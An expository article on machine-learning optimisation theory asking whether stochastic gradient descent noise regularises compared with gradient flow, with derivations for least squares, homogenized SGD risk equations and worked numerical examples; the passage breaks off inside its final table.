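# Does SGD noise act as implicit regularisation in empirical risk minimisation, compared with gradient flow?

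## Empirical risk, gradient flow and SGD noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard algorithm for training machine-learning models, lowers a model's error on a set of training examples in many small steps. It computes each step from a small random sample of the examples, which reduces the computation but makes the step noisy. Since at least the early 1990s, some researchers have thought that this noise steers training towards models that do better on new data. Such an effect would be a form of implicit regularisation, which is a preference for solutions that generalise better, produced by the training algorithm and not by a penalty added to the loss. The natural test is to compare SGD with gradient flow, which descends the same training loss continuously and without noise.

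Published answers conflict. Paquette, Adlam and colleagues proved in *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?* (2022) that in high-dimensional least squares the noise can only worsen performance on new data, though often by very little. Smith, Elsen and De found in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) that some neural networks did better on test data when trained with smaller, noisier batches than with very large ones, even for the same number of steps. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues list work on both sides in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) and leave open whether the noise shapes what a network learns or is merely a computational convenience. Part of the conflict comes from a real difference between the problems, since a least-squares loss is convex and a neural network's is not.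 The rest arises because researchers hold different quantities equal when they compare SGD with a noiseless method.

### Training loss and the noiseless path

Take n training examples, each a vector xᵢ of d features with a number yᵢ to predict. A linear model with parameters w predicts xᵢ·w, and its residual on example i is rᵢ = xᵢ·w − yᵢ. Least squares scores the fit by

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ rᵢ²

This is the training loss, or empirical risk, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the search for a w that makes it small. In use, what matters is the population risk R(w), the expected loss on a new example from the same source. Practitioners estimate it by the test loss, the average loss on examples kept out of training. The definitions are the same for a neural network, except that a non-linear function of w replaces xᵢ·w.

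Gradient descent (GD), also called full-batch training, starts from some w₀, which theorists usually set to zero, and repeats

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − γ ∇L(wₖ), where ∇L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ xᵢ

The learning rate γ scales the step. Let γ shrink towards zero while the number of steps k grows, so that t = γk stays fixed, and the steps merge into a smooth curve, the gradient flow

dw/dt = −∇L(w)

In the language of numerical analysis, GD is the forward Euler method for this differential equation.

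### One step of SGD

SGD replaces the average over all n examples by an average over a random mini-batch of B of them. Write gₖ for this mini-batch gradient and ξₖ = gₖ − ∇L(wₖ) for its error. Then an SGD step is

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − γ ∇L(wₖ) − γ ξₖ

The first two terms are exactly a GD step. If SGD draws the batch uniformly at random, the error ξₖ has mean zero at the current wₖ, so all of the noise sits in the spread of ξₖ. For least squares, with B independent draws, Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani (2020), in *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares*, give that spread in terms of the residuals:

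Cov(ξₖ) = (1/B) C(w), where C(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ − ∇L(w) ∇L(w)ᵀ

For example, a one-parameter model might have two training examples, both with x = 1, and targets 0 and 2. The training loss is lowest at w = 1, where the residuals are 1 and −1. The full gradient is zero there, so GD stops. But the formula gives C = 1, and SGD with B = 1 keeps jumping by γ to one side or the other. If both targets are 1 instead, both residuals and C are zero at w = 1, so SGD stops there too. This second case is an example of the interpolation regime, in which the model can fit every training example exactly.

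SGD noise is large where the model fits badly and shrinks as the residuals shrink. It is also restricted to the span of the training vectors xᵢ, because every term in its covariance C(w) is built from them. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, similarly describe SGD noise in neural networks as dependent on the current parameters and much stronger in some directions than in others. Replacing C(w) with a constant matrix can give qualitatively wrong answers. In a one-parameter problem that the model can fit exactly, Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani show that SGD converges to the solution, while the constant-noise version fluctuates around it indefinitely.

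Over one unit of time t, SGD takes 1/γ steps, and each adds noise with covariance (γ²/B) C(w). The noise per unit of time therefore scales as γ/B, a ratio that many papers call the temperature. Stochastic gradient flow (SGF) builds this scaling into a differential equation:

dw = −∇L(w) dt + √(γ/B) · C(w)^(1/2) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Setting γ/B to zero recovers gradient flow, which makes SGF convenient for comparing SGD with gradient flow, but SGF only approximates SGD. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a closely related equation and notes that its high-dimensional behaviour does not match SGD's exactly.

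Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, measured the gap on a language model with 6.6 million parameters. They started 50 SGD runs from one point and recorded how far they spread along steep directions of the loss. At a learning rate of γ = 0.001, the standard differential equation agreed to within 3% with a formula that keeps the steps discrete. At γ = 0.01, the equation predicted a spread about 23% too small. Results that rely on SGF are therefore safest at small learning rates.

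### What gradient flow already does

Gradient flow regularises without any noise. With more parameters than examples, infinitely many choices of w usually fit the training data perfectly, so the algorithm determines which one is reached. Started from zero, gradient flow only adds multiples of the vectors xᵢ, so w stays in their span. Exactly one perfect fit lies in that span, and it has the smallest norm ‖w‖ of all perfect fits. The same argument applies to SGD, because each of its steps is also a combination of the xᵢ. Zou, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Risk Bounds of Multi-Pass SGD for Least Squares in the Interpolation Regime* that GD and SGD both converge to the minimum-norm solution if their learning rates are suitable. A preference for small norm in this setting is therefore not evidence that noise has an effect.

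Stopping early regularises further. For least squares, gradient flow from zero has an exact solution. Let s be an eigenvalue of XᵀX/n, where X is the matrix whose rows are the xᵢ. A large s marks a direction in which the training inputs vary a lot. Along that direction, gradient flow at time t has covered the fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the distance from zero to its final value. Ridge regression, which minimises L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² and so penalises large parameters explicitly, covers the fraction s/(s + λ). Both shrink the weakly varying directions most, and setting λ = 1/t makes them similar:

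| ts | Gradient flow, 1 − e^(−ts) | Ridge with λ = 1/t, ts/(1 + ts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 |

In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) bounded the risk of gradient flow relative to that of ridge regression. They assumed that the data come from a linear model plus noise, and defined risk as an estimate's expected squared distance from the true parameters. Gradient flow at time t then has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge with penalty 1/t, for every t and every data matrix. The same bound holds for the population risk when averaged over true parameters with no preferred direction. When both methods are tuned optimally, gradient flow's average risk is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. Early stopping is much older than this theorem, having appeared in work on ill-posed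 linear problems by 1974 and in neural-network training by 1989.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) showed in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that for linear regression with well-behaved features, gradient descent with a matched stopping time has risk at most a constant factor times that of ridge. On some problems, its risk shrinks polynomially faster than ridge's as the sample grows, even when the ridge penalty is optimally tuned.

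A low test loss after SGD training is therefore weak evidence about the effect of noise, since gradient flow on the same data might have reached it too. The noise penalty measures this effect as the population risk of SGD minus that of the noiseless path at the same t. The penalty is positive if the noise did harm and negative if it regularised. For least squares, the penalty has an exact formula.

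### Three ways to set SGD beside a noiseless method

"The same t" is only one way to pair the runs. Take n = 50,000 examples, B = 50 and γ = 0.01, and run SGD for ten epochs, where an epoch is n examples' worth of gradients. SGD takes 10,000 steps, reaches t = 10,000 × 0.01 = 100, and computes 500,000 single-example gradients. Three noiseless runs could serve as the baseline:

| What the two runs share | Noiseless run | Its time t | Single-example gradients |
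|---|---|---|---|
| Matched time | Gradient flow up to t = 100 | 100 | None to count (a continuous path) |
| Steps and learning rate | 10,000 steps of GD | 100 | 500,000,000 |
| Computation | 10 steps of GD | 0.1 | 500,000 |

Matched time is the sum of the learning rates used so far, or their integral if the rate varies continuously. It is the cleanest choice for theory because it compares SGD with the path it would follow if its steps were tiny and used the exact gradient. Paquette and colleagues define the training loss as a sum over examples instead of an average, so in their convention k single-example steps with learning rate γ correspond to time γk/n.

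Comparing SGD with gradient flow at matched time, however, mixes the effect of SGD's noise with that of its finite steps. Along a direction with γs = 0.5, two steps of GD cover 75% of the distance and gradient flow covers 63%, although neither is random. Comparing SGD with GD run for the same number of steps at the same learning rate isolates the noise. Zou and colleagues made this comparison for least squares in the interpolation regime and found that SGD's expected risk always exceeds GD's. Separating the two effects matters more in neural networks, because finite full-batch steps have a regularising effect of their own.

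Comparing GD and SGD at equal computation is a different test, because they reach different training times. In the example, ten steps of GD reach only t = 0.1, which resembles a ridge penalty of 10, while SGD reaches t = 100, which resembles a penalty of 0.01. If SGD has the lower test loss, the most likely reason is that GD has barely begun to fit the data. SGD's speed is a real practical advantage, but Paquette and colleagues warn that, because any experiment has a finite computing budget, SGD may look like a better regulariser when it is only a faster optimiser.

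Experimenters face the same choice, which Smith and colleagues describe in terms of training budgets. A constant epoch budget fixes the computation, a constant step budget fixes the number of updates, and an unlimited budget lets training continue for as long as needed to maximise test accuracy. Smith and colleagues report the objection that much of the apparent benefit of small batches came from constant epoch budgets, under which small batches take more steps, or from poorly tuned learning rates for large batches. Their own experiments therefore include constant step budgets, with a separate search for the best learning rate at each batch size. This is fair to both small and large batches, but it differs from the second row of the table because the two runs may have different learning rates and so different matched times.

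### How SGD draws its batches

The covariance formula above assumes sampling with replacement, so an example can appear twice in a batch. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) notes that drawing each batch without replacement, independently of earlier batches, multiplies the noise covariance by (n − B)/(n − 1). This factor is 0.999 for n = 50,000 and B = 50, and it reaches zero only at B = n, where SGD becomes GD.

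Most deep-learning code instead shuffles the data at the start of each epoch and works through them in that order, so SGD sees every example once before any repeats. This random reshuffling correlates the errors of the batches. If w stayed fixed for an epoch, these errors would cancel exactly, because together the batches make up the whole training set. Since w moves, they cancel only partially, and *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size* (2026) points out that the total gradient over an epoch is then a biased estimate. The noise is still usually smaller than when sampling with replacement. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) gives optimisation errors of order 1/T after T steps with replacement and n/T² with reshuffling, so reshuffling has the smaller error once T is well above n.

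Ignashin and colleagues compared reshuffling with sampling with replacement on a 386-parameter network trained on MNIST, keeping the starting point the same and changing only the sampling rule. Reshuffling strongly reduced the spread between runs, while the average path stayed close to the one with replacement. Most exact theory assumes independent draws, so it probably overstates the noise in ordinary reshuffled training.

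One-pass SGD, also called streaming or online SGD, uses each example once. Every example is a fresh draw from the population, so the expected step follows the gradient of the population risk rather than that of the training loss. Multi-pass SGD reuses its examples and can overfit them if it runs for long enough. One-pass SGD and SGD with replacement differ even over n steps, because n single-example draws with replacement cover only about 63% of the training set, whereas one pass uses all of it. Comparing one-pass SGD with full-batch GD on the same n examples changes both the objective and the noise level. Wu and colleagues found that in linear regression neither method is better in general, since GD's risk is polynomially lower on some problems and one-pass SGD's is on others.

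## Why noise cannot lower the expected risk in least squares

In least squares, if we train the same model many times from the same starting point with different random batches, the average of the resulting parameters lies on the path of full-batch gradient descent. The population risk is convex, so the average risk of these runs is at least the risk at their average parameters. SGD noise therefore cannot lower the expected risk below that of full-batch gradient descent, whatever distribution the data come from.

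### The average run follows the noiseless path

Write S = XᵀX/n and b = Xᵀy/n. The gradient of the least-squares training loss is then

∇L(w) = Sw − b

Because this is linear in w, the average gradient over several points equals the gradient at their average. Fix the training set and let E denote the average over the random batches. The batch error ξₖ has mean zero whatever the current wₖ, so averaging both sides of an SGD step gives

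E[wₖ₊₁] = E[wₖ] − γ E[∇L(wₖ)] = E[wₖ] − γ ∇L(E[wₖ])

This is the GD update applied to E[wₖ]. Both methods start from the same w₀, so E[wₖ] equals the GD iterate ŵₖ at every step. This holds for any batch size and for noise of any size or shape, including noise that grows with the residuals. The learning rate can also vary over training, provided that its schedule does not depend on the sampled batches.

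Ali and colleagues solved the equation for stochastic gradient flow, a continuous-time model of SGD. The solution is the gradient-flow path plus an integral of all the past noise, in which older noise has shrunk more. This integral has mean zero, so the average path is the gradient-flow path. Stochastic gradient flow therefore has exactly the same bias (the systematic error in the average estimate) as gradient flow, and mini-batching adds only variance.

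### Convexity turns scatter into extra risk

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For such a function, Jensen's inequality says that the average of its values at several points is at least its value at the average point. The population risk of a linear model under squared loss is convex, so

E[R(wₖ)] ≥ R(E[wₖ]) = R(ŵₖ)

For squared loss the gap has an exact expression. Let H be the average of xxᵀ over the population, and use half the squared error as the loss. Then

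E[R(wₖ)] − R(ŵₖ) = ½ tr(H Cov(wₖ))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The right-hand side is the scatter of the runs, weighted by how much each direction matters for predictions on new data. Some runs deviate in a helpful direction and others in a harmful one, and to first order these effects cancel. The squared deviations remain, and they only add risk.

### A problem with two training examples

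The earlier example, with x = 1 for both training points and targets 0 and 2, shows the effect in numbers. If new examples also have x = 1 and their targets average 0.5, the best parameter is 0.5, and the excess risk of w (its risk above the minimum) is ½(w − 0.5)². The training loss is lowest at w = 1, because the targets in this small sample happen to average 1 instead of 0.5. SGD starts at w = 0 with γ = 0.5 and B = 1, so each step moves w halfway towards one of the two training targets, picked at random.

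| Steps | GD's w, also the mean of SGD | Variance of SGD | Excess risk of GD | Expected excess risk of SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.313 | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.328 | 0.070 | 0.234 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.292 |

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) gives the long-run variance of SGD with a constant learning rate γ on a one-dimensional quadratic as γσ²/(s(2 − γs)), where s is the curvature and σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise, but the variance is the same for any independent noise of constant variance. Here γ = 0.5 and s = σ² = 1, so the variance tends to 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. Half of this variance, 0.167, is the noise penalty, which raises the excess risk from 0.125 to 0.292. At γ = 0.01 the penalty would be only about 0.0025.

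GD passes through the true value after one step, so stopping there gives zero excess risk. After one step, SGD is at either 0 or 1, both 0.5 away from the true value, and its expected excess risk is no lower than the untrained model's. Further SGD steps increase this risk.

### The continuous-time lemma and early stopping

Paquette and colleagues state the argument as a lemma about differential equations of the form

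dw = −γ ∇L(w) dt + Σₜ^(1/2) dW

in which Σₜ is the covariance of the noise. They assume that

- the training objective is least squares, with or without a ridge penalty;
- the noise covariance Σₜ stays below some fixed bound;
- the population risk R is convex.

The expected risk of SGD at time t is then at least the risk of gradient flow at the matched time γt, for every t ≥ 0. Because the gradient is linear, the mean of SGD follows the gradient-flow path, and Jensen's inequality gives the inequality between the risks. Fatou's lemma, a standard result about limits of averages, extends it to the limit of infinite time.

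At any finite time, the result holds as long as the accumulated noise has mean zero, even if the noise is unbounded. This matters because real SGD noise grows with the training loss, which has no upper limit.

The limiting risk with noise is strictly higher than that of gradient flow under two stronger conditions. The population risk must be strictly convex, and the noise must persist in every direction. SGD on a model with more parameters than examples and no ridge penalty fails the second condition, because its noise stays within the span of the training vectors. In that case, the noise may add nothing to the limiting risk.

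The lemma does not require R to come from the same distribution as the training data. Paquette and colleagues point out that it therefore covers distribution shift, where a model is applied to data of a different kind from its training data. In least squares, noise does not on average make a model more robust to such changes.

Noise cannot lower the expected risk under early stopping either. Suppose SGD reaches its lowest expected risk at time t. Gradient flow has a risk at least as low at the matched time, and its risk at its own best stopping time is no higher. So the best-stopped SGD cannot beat the best-stopped gradient flow. Similarly, if gradient flow overfits because it runs for too long, SGD overfits too.

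### The same result for SGD itself

The lemma concerns a differential equation, but SGD takes discrete steps. Zou and colleagues proved a version for SGD with one example per step, sampled with replacement, a constant learning rate and a model that can fit all the training data. They showed that after any number of steps, the expected excess risk of SGD equals the excess risk of GD, at the same learning rate and step count, plus a fluctuation error.

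Their proof follows the average squared distance, in matrix form, between the SGD iterate and the minimum-norm solution. Each SGD step shrinks this matrix exactly as a GD step would, and then adds γ² times the covariance of the batch error. Repeating this over k steps gives

fluctuation error = (γ²/2) Σⱼ tr[H (I − γS)^(k−1−j) Nⱼ (I − γS)^(k−1−j)]

where j runs from 0 to k − 1, I is the identity matrix and Nⱼ is the covariance of the batch error at step j, averaged over runs. Each term is the noise from one step after the remaining k − 1 − j steps have damped it. No term can be negative. Zou and colleagues call the total always positive, although it is zero in degenerate cases, such as a training set of identical examples, where every batch gives the full gradient.

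GD does at least as well as SGD when both use the learning rate and step count that suit SGD best. Zou and colleagues conclude that optimally tuned GD generalises better than optimally tuned SGD in this setting, though GD may need more computation.

They illustrated the theorem with a simulation using d = 256 parameters and n = 128 training examples, so that a perfect fit existed. They drew the true parameters from a standard normal distribution and gave the targets noise of variance 1. The eigenvalues of the feature covariance fell off as i⁻² in one problem and more slowly, as i⁻¹ log⁻²(i + 10), in the other. They ran GD and SGD with learning rates of 0.2 and 0.02, and averaged the risk of SGD over 100 repeats. GD had the lower excess risk, as the theorem requires. The theorem is an exact identity, so the simulation adds little evidence for it, but it confirms that the gap can be visible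 on a problem of modest size.

The proof assumes a perfect fit only for convenience. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (Chen, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) obtains the same split without that assumption, for a linear model trained on a random projection of the features. The result allows the batch size to change during training. With the learning rates and the number of steps held fixed, the batch sizes affect only the fluctuation around GD, not GD's own bias and variance. Chen and colleagues therefore describe batch size as a control on noise "rather than a deterministic regularizer".

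### Which premises can fail

The inequality holds for the risk averaged over runs, so a single SGD run can still have lower risk than GD. In the two-example problem, the long-run position of SGD at γ = 0.5 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, so half of the runs end closer to 0.5 than GD does. Their average excess risk is about 0.04, compared with 0.54 for the other half and 0.125 for GD. The inequality also assumes that the stopping time is chosen in advance. If the true value were 1.5, gradient flow from zero would never reach it, but someone who monitored an SGD run on held-out data could stop it when it passed nearby.

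Such luck matters less in large problems. Paquette and colleagues proved that, for high-dimensional least squares with suitably random data, the training and population risks of a single SGD run stay close to deterministic curves over any fixed length of training. The probability of a noticeable departure falls faster than any inverse power of the dimension. Almost every run therefore has nearly the average risk, so picking a good run gains little.

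This result requires each batch gradient to equal the full gradient on average, given the current parameters. Independently drawn batches meet this condition even if no example appears twice within a batch, as in Chen and colleagues' setup. Random reshuffling does not meet it. *Error dynamics of mini-batch gradient descent with random reshuffling for least squares* (Lok, Sonthalia and Rebrova, 2024) shows that the average of the reshuffled runs departs from the gradient descent path at a finite learning rate, although the scatter around that average still only adds risk.

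The argument does not apply to one-pass SGD, which descends the population risk rather than the empirical risk. It is therefore consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that one-pass SGD outperforms even optimally stopped GD on some least-squares problems. The argument also does not cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each step using recent gradients, because the noise then affects the step size. It still holds with ordinary momentum, which keeps the update linear.

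The premise that the risk is convex can fail even for a linear model, if the measure of success is classification accuracy instead of squared error. Suppose the noiseless model misclassifies a test point. Noise can make some runs classify it correctly, while the others make the same error as the noiseless model. Average accuracy on that point then rises, although the expected squared error does not fall. Experiments on neural networks often report accuracy, so they could show a benefit of noise that the least-squares theorems do not rule out.

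The test loss of a neural network is not convex in the parameters. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, gives different parameters for the same function. The midpoint between the two settings usually computes a different function with a higher test loss, which could not happen if the loss were convex. Where the risk curves downwards, scatter around a point can lower the average risk.

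If the slope of the training loss changes unevenly around a point, the effects of equal random steps to the left and right do not cancel, and the mean of the SGD runs moves off the noiseless path. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that this happens even for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so have a single minimum. With a constant learning rate γ, SGD ends up oscillating around an average position. For a quadratic loss, whose gradient is linear, that position is the minimum, but for other losses it can differ from the minimum by an amount of order γ.

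Neural networks violate the convexity and linearity premises, and the usual reshuffled training also violates the sampling premise. The main exception is a network in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move from their starting values. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model, so the argument holds approximately for squared loss. For other networks, the displaced average could be better or worse than the noiseless path, and Jensen's inequality does not determine which. Paquette and colleagues say that their results do not rule out a benefit of noise in non-convex problems. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) states that the differences in generalisation between SGD and gradient flow on such problems "remain a mystery".

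## An exact formula for the excess risk caused by SGD noise

Jensen's inequality gives the sign of the noise penalty but not its size. Zou and colleagues' exact formula for the fluctuation error contains the noise covariance at every step, which depends on the current residuals and therefore on all the earlier noise. *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (Paquette, Paquette and colleagues, 2022) removes this difficulty for high-dimensional least squares. In its setting, the strength of the noise depends on the past only through the current training loss. The training and population risks of SGD then solve two integral equations, and the noise penalty is a single term in one of them.

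### Homogenized SGD

Paquette and colleagues study least squares with an optional ridge penalty δ and use the summed training loss:

ℒ(w) = ½ Σᵢ rᵢ², f(w) = ℒ(w) + (δ/2)‖w‖²

Here ℒ is n times the averaged loss L, and f is the function that SGD minimises. The Hessian of ℒ (its matrix of second derivatives) is G = XᵀX. If the inputs have a mean squared length of 1, the trace of G is n. Each SGD step uses one random example i:

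wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − γₖ rᵢ xᵢ − (γₖδ/n) wₖ

The ridge term is the same whichever example SGD draws, so it adds no noise. Time t counts epochs, so t = k/n. Homogenized SGD (HSGD), which two groups introduced simultaneously in 2021, is the differential equation

dw = −γ(t) ∇f(w) dt + γ(t) √((2/n) ℒ(w) G) dW

where W is again Brownian motion. Without its last term, this is gradient flow on f, run to the matched time Γ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ γ(s) ds.

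The noise term is a simplified version of the real one. A step of SGD has noise covariance γ²C(w), and an epoch has n steps. Apart from the factor γ², the noise of one epoch therefore has covariance

nC(w) = Σᵢ rᵢ² xᵢxᵢᵀ − (1/n) ∇ℒ(w) ∇ℒ(w)ᵀ

HSGD drops the last term and replaces the sum by

(1/n) (Σᵢ rᵢ²) (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ) = (2/n) ℒ(w) G

This treats the size of an example's residual as unrelated to the direction of its input. The noise then has a fixed shape, given by G, and only its strength changes with the training loss.

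The replacement could be poor for individual parameters, but the risks are quadratic functions of w, and the noise affects a quadratic q only through the sum Σᵢ rᵢ² · xᵢᵀ(∇²q)xᵢ. In high dimensions, xᵢᵀ(∇²q)xᵢ is a sum of many small contributions, so it is nearly the same for every example. Replacing it with its average, tr(∇²q G)/n, leaves only Σᵢ rᵢ², which is 2ℒ(w). Paquette and colleagues call this step their key lemma. The dropped term matters little for a similar reason. Its effect on ‖w‖², for instance, is at most ‖G‖/tr(G) times that of the term HSGD keeps, where ‖G‖ is the largest eigenvalue of G. This ratio is small unless a few directions dominate the data.

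### The equivalence theorem

Paquette and colleagues proved that HSGD and SGD give nearly the same values for quadratic statistics when the dimension d is large. Such statistics include the training loss, the population risk under squared loss and the squared distance from the true parameters. Over any fixed number of epochs, the probability that the two values ever differ by more than d^(−ε/2), for some fixed ε > 0, falls faster than any inverse power of d.

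The parameters themselves need not agree. Paquette and colleagues expect that no pairing of the two random processes would keep w for SGD close to w for HSGD. The theorem requires the following:

- The number of examples n lies between two fixed positive powers of d, so n and d need not be proportional.
- The learning rate is a bounded, continuous function of the number of epochs, γₖ = γ(k/n).
- The norms of X and y stay bounded as the problem grows. For y this is only a choice of units.
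- No training example has an outsized influence on the fit.
- The starting point and the Hessian of the statistic do not line up with particular directions of the data. Starting from zero always satisfies the condition on the starting point.

The main condition is the one on influence. Paquette and colleagues state it through the resolvent (zI − XXᵀ)⁻¹, an n × n matrix with one row per example, for complex numbers z on a curve around the eigenvalues of XXᵀ. Its off-diagonal entries must be close to zero, its diagonal entries close to equal, and the entries of its product with y close to zero, all to within n^(θ−1/2) for some θ below ½. Linear regression with Gaussian inputs satisfies this with high probability, as do many other designs with independent rows. A data set in which a few inputs have much larger norms than the rest would not.

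Nothing in the list requires a small learning rate, as stochastic gradient flow does. Paquette and colleagues note that the proven error bound for that equation covers only about 1/n of an epoch and has an error of order γ. HSGD needs a large dimension instead. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue g, each step closes on average a fraction γg/n of the gap to the minimum. If g is far below n, this fraction is very small even at γ = 1, and thousands of steps together approximate a smooth curve. Full-batch GD on the averaged loss, with the same γ and number of steps, then also stays close to gradient flow. In this setting, comparing SGD with gradient flow at matched time isolates the effect of the noise, because the finite step size has almost no effect of its own.

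To prove the theorem, Paquette and colleagues let the SGD steps happen at random times, on average n per epoch, which leaves the sequence of steps unchanged. They split the change in a quadratic statistic into a drift, a contribution from the squared noise and a remainder with mean zero. Given the key lemma, the drift and the noise contribution have the same form as for HSGD, and the remainder shrinks as the dimension grows. The drift of one quadratic depends on other quadratics, so they track a family of quadratics, built from resolvents, together.

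Earlier work by members of the same group indicates that mini-batch SGD behaves like single-example SGD with time rescaled, if each batch is a vanishing fraction of the training set.

### Two equations for the two risks

The drift of HSGD is linear in w, so the equation has an explicit solution. Let v(τ) be gradient flow on f at time τ. Then

w(t) = v(Γ(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ γ(s) e^(−(G+δI)(Γ(t)−Γ(s))) √((2/n) ℒ(w(s)) G) dW(s)

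The integral collects the noise from every earlier time s, damped by the training since then. Substituting this into ℒ gives three terms: the loss on the gradient-flow path, a cross term and the square of the integral. The cross term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. The square averages to an integral that contains the expected training loss at earlier times. Writing Ψ for the expected training loss and Ω for the expected population risk, the same calculation for both gives

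Ψ(t) = ℒ(v(Γ(t))) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t, s; G) Ψ(s) ds

Ω(t) = R(v(Γ(t))) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t, s; H) Ψ(s) ds

K(t, s; P) = (γ(s)²/n) tr[ G P e^(−2(G+δI)(Γ(t)−Γ(s))) ]

where H is again the average of xxᵀ over new inputs, which is the Hessian of the population risk. The equation for Ψ is a Volterra equation, in which the unknown function at time t depends on an integral over its own past. Each part of the product KΨ has a separate role:

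| Part | Role |
|---|---|
| γ(s)²Ψ(s)/n | Strength of the noise at time s: the squared learning rate times the training loss per example |
| G | Directions in which the noise acts, weighted by how much the training inputs vary along them |
| P | Curvature of the risk in question: G for the training loss, H for the population risk |
| e^(−2(G+δI)(Γ(t)−Γ(s))) | Share of the squared noise from time s that remains at time t |

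The exponential decays fastest in directions where the training inputs vary a lot, so the effect of SGD noise fades quickly there. The effect lasts much longer in directions where the inputs vary little, unless a ridge penalty damps it.

The noise penalty is the last term of the equation for Ω:

Ω(t) − R(v(Γ(t))) = ∫₀ᵗ K(t, s; H) Ψ(s) ds

In *Implicit Regularization or Implicit Conditioning?*, Paquette and colleagues call this the excess risk due to SGD. It cannot be negative, consistent with Jensen's inequality. It is the continuous-time counterpart of Zou and colleagues' fluctuation error. Their sum becomes this integral when the covariance Nⱼ is set to (2Ψ/n)(G/n) and an exponential replaces the repeated GD steps.

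Noise raises the training loss, and the higher loss makes later steps noisier. One can solve for Ψ by applying the kernel repeatedly to the gradient-flow loss and adding all the resulting terms to the original loss. The noise also affects the population risk, which does not feed back into the noise.

Ψ and Ω are averages over runs, and they are also deterministic curves that almost every run follows in high dimensions. For HSGD, this holds without the resolvent conditions. It mainly requires the largest eigenvalue of G to be smaller than n by a factor that grows as a power of d. The noise then spreads over many directions, whose random contributions largely cancel.

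The penalty need not grow steadily during training, as a simple case shows. Suppose that the inputs vary equally in all directions and n is much larger than d, so that G is close to (n/d)I. Let u = γnt/d, and let R* be the lowest possible risk. If the starting risk is R* + e₀, the equations give

R(v) = R* + e₀e^(−2u), Ω = R* + e∞ + (e₀ − e∞)e^(−(2−γ)u), e∞ = γR*/(2 − γ)

With R* = 0.5, e₀ = 5 and γ = 1, the penalty peaks near u = 0.8, after about 0.8d steps. Gradient flow then has a risk of 1.51 and SGD has 3.03. Both risks keep falling, to 0.5 and 1.0 respectively. The penalty is largest early because the training loss is still high, which makes the noise large.

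### The limit of long training

With a constant learning rate, K depends only on the time difference t − s. Integrating the exponential over all later times gives the total training loss that one unit of loss adds through its noise:

m = (γ/2n) tr[G²(G + δI)⁻¹]

In the long run, Ψ equals the final gradient-flow loss plus m times itself. Solving for it, and integrating the kernel for Ω in the same way, gives

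Ψ∞ = ℒ(v(∞)) / (1 − m)

noise penalty → (γΨ∞/2n) tr[H G (G + δI)⁻¹]

The factor 1/(1 − m) is the sum 1 + m + m² + …, one term for each round of feedback. The sum is finite only if m < 1, which sets the stability limit

γ < 2 / ( (1/n) tr[G²(G + δI)⁻¹] )

With no ridge penalty and inputs of mean squared length 1, the trace is n and γ must be below 2. Above the limit, the feedback outgrows the damping and the training loss diverges, even on problems that gradient flow can fit exactly. A learning rate that varies and then settles at a value γ below the limit gives the same limiting penalty as a constant γ. The penalty vanishes if γ tends to zero slowly enough, or if ℒ(v(∞)) is zero and γ settles below the limit.

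The equivalence theorem covers a fixed number of epochs as the dimension grows, and these formulas come from taking the long-time limit afterwards. They therefore describe a large model trained for many epochs, and the theorem does not guarantee that they hold for a model of fixed size trained forever.

In the trace, a direction with eigenvalue g has weight g/(g + δ), so a ridge penalty removes most of the noise penalty from directions with g well below δ. Paquette and colleagues point out that this reduction can be substantial when the population risk has many small eigenvalues. Without a ridge penalty, and with G invertible, the trace is tr(H), the mean squared length of the new inputs, so a shift in the test distribution changes the final noise penalty only if it changes this mean.

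### A Gaussian example

The following numbers are a calculation from the theorem, and Paquette and colleagues do not report them. The inputs are Gaussian with independent features of variance 1/d, so their mean squared length is 1. The label noise has variance 1, d/n = 0.5, and there is no ridge penalty.

Gradient flow ends at the ordinary least-squares solution. Its population risk is 1.0, of which 0.5 comes from irreducible noise in new labels and ½ · 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 from estimation error. Fitting d parameters absorbs part of the training noise, which leaves a summed training loss of (n − d)/2 = n/4.

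For SGD, m = γ/2, so

Ψ∞ = (n/4)/(1 − γ/2) = n/(2(2 − γ))

The trace in the penalty is tr(H) = 1, and the noise penalty is

(γ/2n) · n/(2(2 − γ)) = 0.25 · γ/(2 − γ)

| γ | Final training loss per example | Noise penalty | Population risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.250 | 0 | 1.000 |
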